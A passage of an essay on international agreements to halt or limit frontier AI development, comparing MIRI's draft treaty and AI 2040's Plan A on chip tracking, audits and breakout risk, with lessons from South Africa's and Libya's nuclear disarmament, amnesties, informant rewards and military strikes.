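Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ownership limit would affect few private individuals. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 in about 28 hours, and the 500,000 chips of the covert program in AI 2040 could do it in 34 minutes. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data. The ban on large training runs therefore depends almost entirely on finding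 the chips.

For this reason, the draft would have governments track down existing chips as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues think voluntary registration would fail because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for the chips, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to them.

The draft also bans research on better AI methods. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of about three each year, 10^24 FLOP would after five years achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 now, and a fixed compute limit would be almost useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview many of them. The research ban is probably the easiest rule to break, though, because developing an idea doesn't require a power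 station. A secret discovery would be most useful to a government that also had hidden chips.

The agreement would give members something to lose. They could keep running their existing AI models and operating chips under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to new chips and the machines that make them. A country that kept working toward superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans, and members could eventually disrupt the work by force. If members attacked only undeclared or forbidden work, declaring a site used for permitted work would protect it. After a surprise strike on every data center an attacker can find, owners would expect any site they declared to become a target.

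The draft treats any unauthorized AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes cheating riskier, but it also makes it dangerous for a government that has already done such work to admit it, which could discourage declarations. A grace period for declaring past violations would reduce the problem.

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council. The council would approve surprise inspections and decide by consensus, so either country could block a search of its own territory unless the detailed inspection rules override this. Both could still use their own spies and satellites. Other countries would have less influence, and one that distrusts both Washington and Beijing might see a small hidden program as its only protection.

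Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and they suggest starting with transparency measures. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

### Shared audits and a rising limit

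AI 2040: Plan A also begins with joint control of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would move nearly all their chips into licensed data centers, called whitesites, that each country could audit. MIRI's draft would stop progress, but Plan A would raise the permitted level of AI capability in both countries at the same pace, and people everywhere could use the resulting models.

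A limit on legal AI development that rises over time makes a hidden program less attractive. Suppose legal developers take ten years to do work that would take the scenario's hidden program about 14. The hidden program would fall steadily behind them, whereas under a complete halt it would slowly pull ahead. But legal AI also becomes more powerful, so the plan depends on keeping it under control.

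The project thinks China would accept because it shares some American worries about AI and is currently losing the race, which makes a guaranteed tie attractive. Other countries would get access to the AI models, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth AI creates. The United States would have to give up its lead, so it has a stronger motive than China to withhold its best methods.

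Plan A would make covert AI development difficult by opening almost all AI research to outsiders. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, researchers anywhere could read a company's training code and repeat its experiments, though model weights and customer data would stay protected. Competitors would be especially good at noticing violations because they understand the work, and they would have a reason to report them.

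METR has much less access now. For its survey of risks at the leading AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, the companies' lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss the full material. During one test of a company's safeguards, one employee had to keep what he knew from his own manager for three weeks. The blog's author expects that governments will probably have to settle for a stricter version of such outside audits, because full openness would destroy the companies' valuable trade secrets. Full openness could also lead a company to keep its best idea in an unregistered laboratory, displacing the work into hiding even though nobody had attacked the company.

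According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of moving too slowly is that the agreement collapses. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was in full operation for little more than two years before the United States withdrew.

### Chips waiting for the deal to fail

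A collapse would leave both countries with the idle computing capacity that Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". Plan A would create a lot of it, because the plan restricts research while the number of chips keeps growing. MIRI's draft has a milder version of this problem. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might break out of their agreement quickly because the chips would still exist, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories.

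They reply that strong inspections and the will to enforce the rules should be enough, and that dismantling everything would lose the economic value of existing AI. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that a version of its plan could limit chips instead of research, which might be easier to enforce. But it preferred to allow growth in chips, which hidden programs can't copy.

Both arguments have merit, because idle chips affect large and small cheaters differently. Open developers could use them to overtake a small hidden program, but a great power with half the world's chips could gain a lot by leaving the agreement suddenly. It would need to hide its plan for the restart beforehand, including software, trained staff and a date, none of which satellites can see. Auditors inside the data centers would notice the restart, so the other side's safety would depend on how fast it could respond.

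### What South Africa and Libya received for disarming

Two governments gave up secret nuclear weapons programs without first losing a war. South Africa had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region, so the threat that had justified the bombs was fading. De Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians think his government also wanted to keep the bombs from a future black majority government.

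South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President de Klerk did not tell parliament about them until March 1993. He then let IAEA inspectors visit any site they chose, and they compared old production records with the uranium on hand. The country kept the uranium under inspection, and no official went to prison for having built the bombs.

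South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before admitting it had built them, so there were none left to attack when it did. An AI developer could likewise delete its model before admitting it existed, but outsiders would find the deletion much harder to confirm. If a government kept back enough uranium for a bomb, inspectors could notice that it was missing from the accounts, whereas a developer could keep a copy of the model's weights without creating any such discrepancy.

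Libya gave up an active nuclear weapons program. In 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted to escape years of sanctions, and his negotiators sought assurances that the United States did not intend to overthrow him. The seizure of a centrifuge shipment bound for Libya added to the pressure. Gaddafi renounced the program in December, and American planes began removing its equipment the next month. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

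In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, NATO countries bombed them, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said in March that Libya's disarmament was a way to prepare the country for invasion. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment. When the American official John Bolton proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korea's government responded furiously.

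The lesson they drew is disputable. Western governments intervened because of the uprising, more than seven years after the bargain, and a program that had failed for over twenty years would probably not have protected Gaddafi. North Korea had already tested a bomb in 2006, so Libya's fate can't explain why it built one. But Libya's fate gave other governments a reason to distrust any promise that might have to outlast the leaders who made it. Under Plan A, governments would have to rely on such promises for more than a decade.

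### Amnesty, payment and informants

An amnesty would let owners declare hidden chips without punishment, and would probably work best on people who had bought them for profit. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many types of rifle and shotgun, bought about 650,000 guns from their owners, and did not prosecute people who handed them in during the amnesty. At 2025 prices, buying the roughly one million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not expect to trace would cost about $31 billion. Rich countries could afford that, but the payment would not tempt a government that wanted its own superintelligence.

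If owners expect a better payment later, they will wait to sell, and a price above the market rate would encourage smugglers to acquire more chips to sell. A fixed deadline and a rule limiting payment to chips bought before the announcement would help with both problems. Paying only to close known sites can also leave room for other work, as happened when North Korea turned to uranium enrichment under the 1994 freeze. A suppressor should therefore also pay for access that would reveal such work.

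A ban on AI development also needs to offer something to the scientists it puts out of work. In 1994 former staff of South Africa's bomb program, unhappy with the terms of their dismissal, threatened to reveal its secrets unless they received more money. Engineers leaving a banned AI program would have more potential employers than the South Africans did, including secret programs. Jobs in legal AI research, which Plan A would preserve and MIRI's halt would greatly reduce, might keep many of them out of secret work.

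Even small rewards for informants could make a covert program much more likely to be exposed if it needs many people. Suppose 500 people know about a hidden site, and each has an independent 0.05 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 22 percent. If a reward and a safe place to live raise each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 63 percent. The owner can respond by telling fewer people what the project is for, but that slows the work.

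Informants have to trust the protection they receive. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programs, fled to Jordan in 1995 and told inspectors about those programs. He returned to Iraq the following February after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

### What a strike can and cannot supply

Every alternative needs something from the suppressor that a surprise attack can't provide.

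| Design | What the other side gains by staying visible | What the suppressor has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise strike | Nothing | Weapons and a list of targets |
| Threatened sabotage | AI work short of the red line | Clear warnings, and restraint if the rival stops |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Supervised use of chips and existing models | Inspectors, help from chip makers, and limits on its own work |
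| Plan A | The same, with newer models and a share of the wealth | All of these, and access to its own research |

A suppressor that warns its target loses surprise and gives the target time to move its chips. A small group using a pivotal act faces the further problem that it can't offer sanctions relief, protection from other states or a seat on a council. It could offer access to very powerful AI if it had any, but other governments would have to trust a group that had just attacked them.

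Unlike an agreement, a strike needs no consent, so it can target a state that would never sign, and neither the United States nor China could veto it. It can happen in days if a rival is about to finish a dangerous system, whereas negotiations can take years. It can also destroy chips and factories that an agreement would leave in place, so a country that later wanted to race would have to rebuild first. However, a strike only works on sites the attacker can find.

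Force can combine some of the advantages if it comes with terms, as it did in Iraq in 1991. But Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions for years, and nobody could impose that on the United States or China at a tolerable risk. Against a smaller country, a coalition could announce that it would attack undeclared sites and leave declared ones alone. The promise would be hardest to believe in a country such as Iran, where attackers have already bombed sites that inspectors were visiting.
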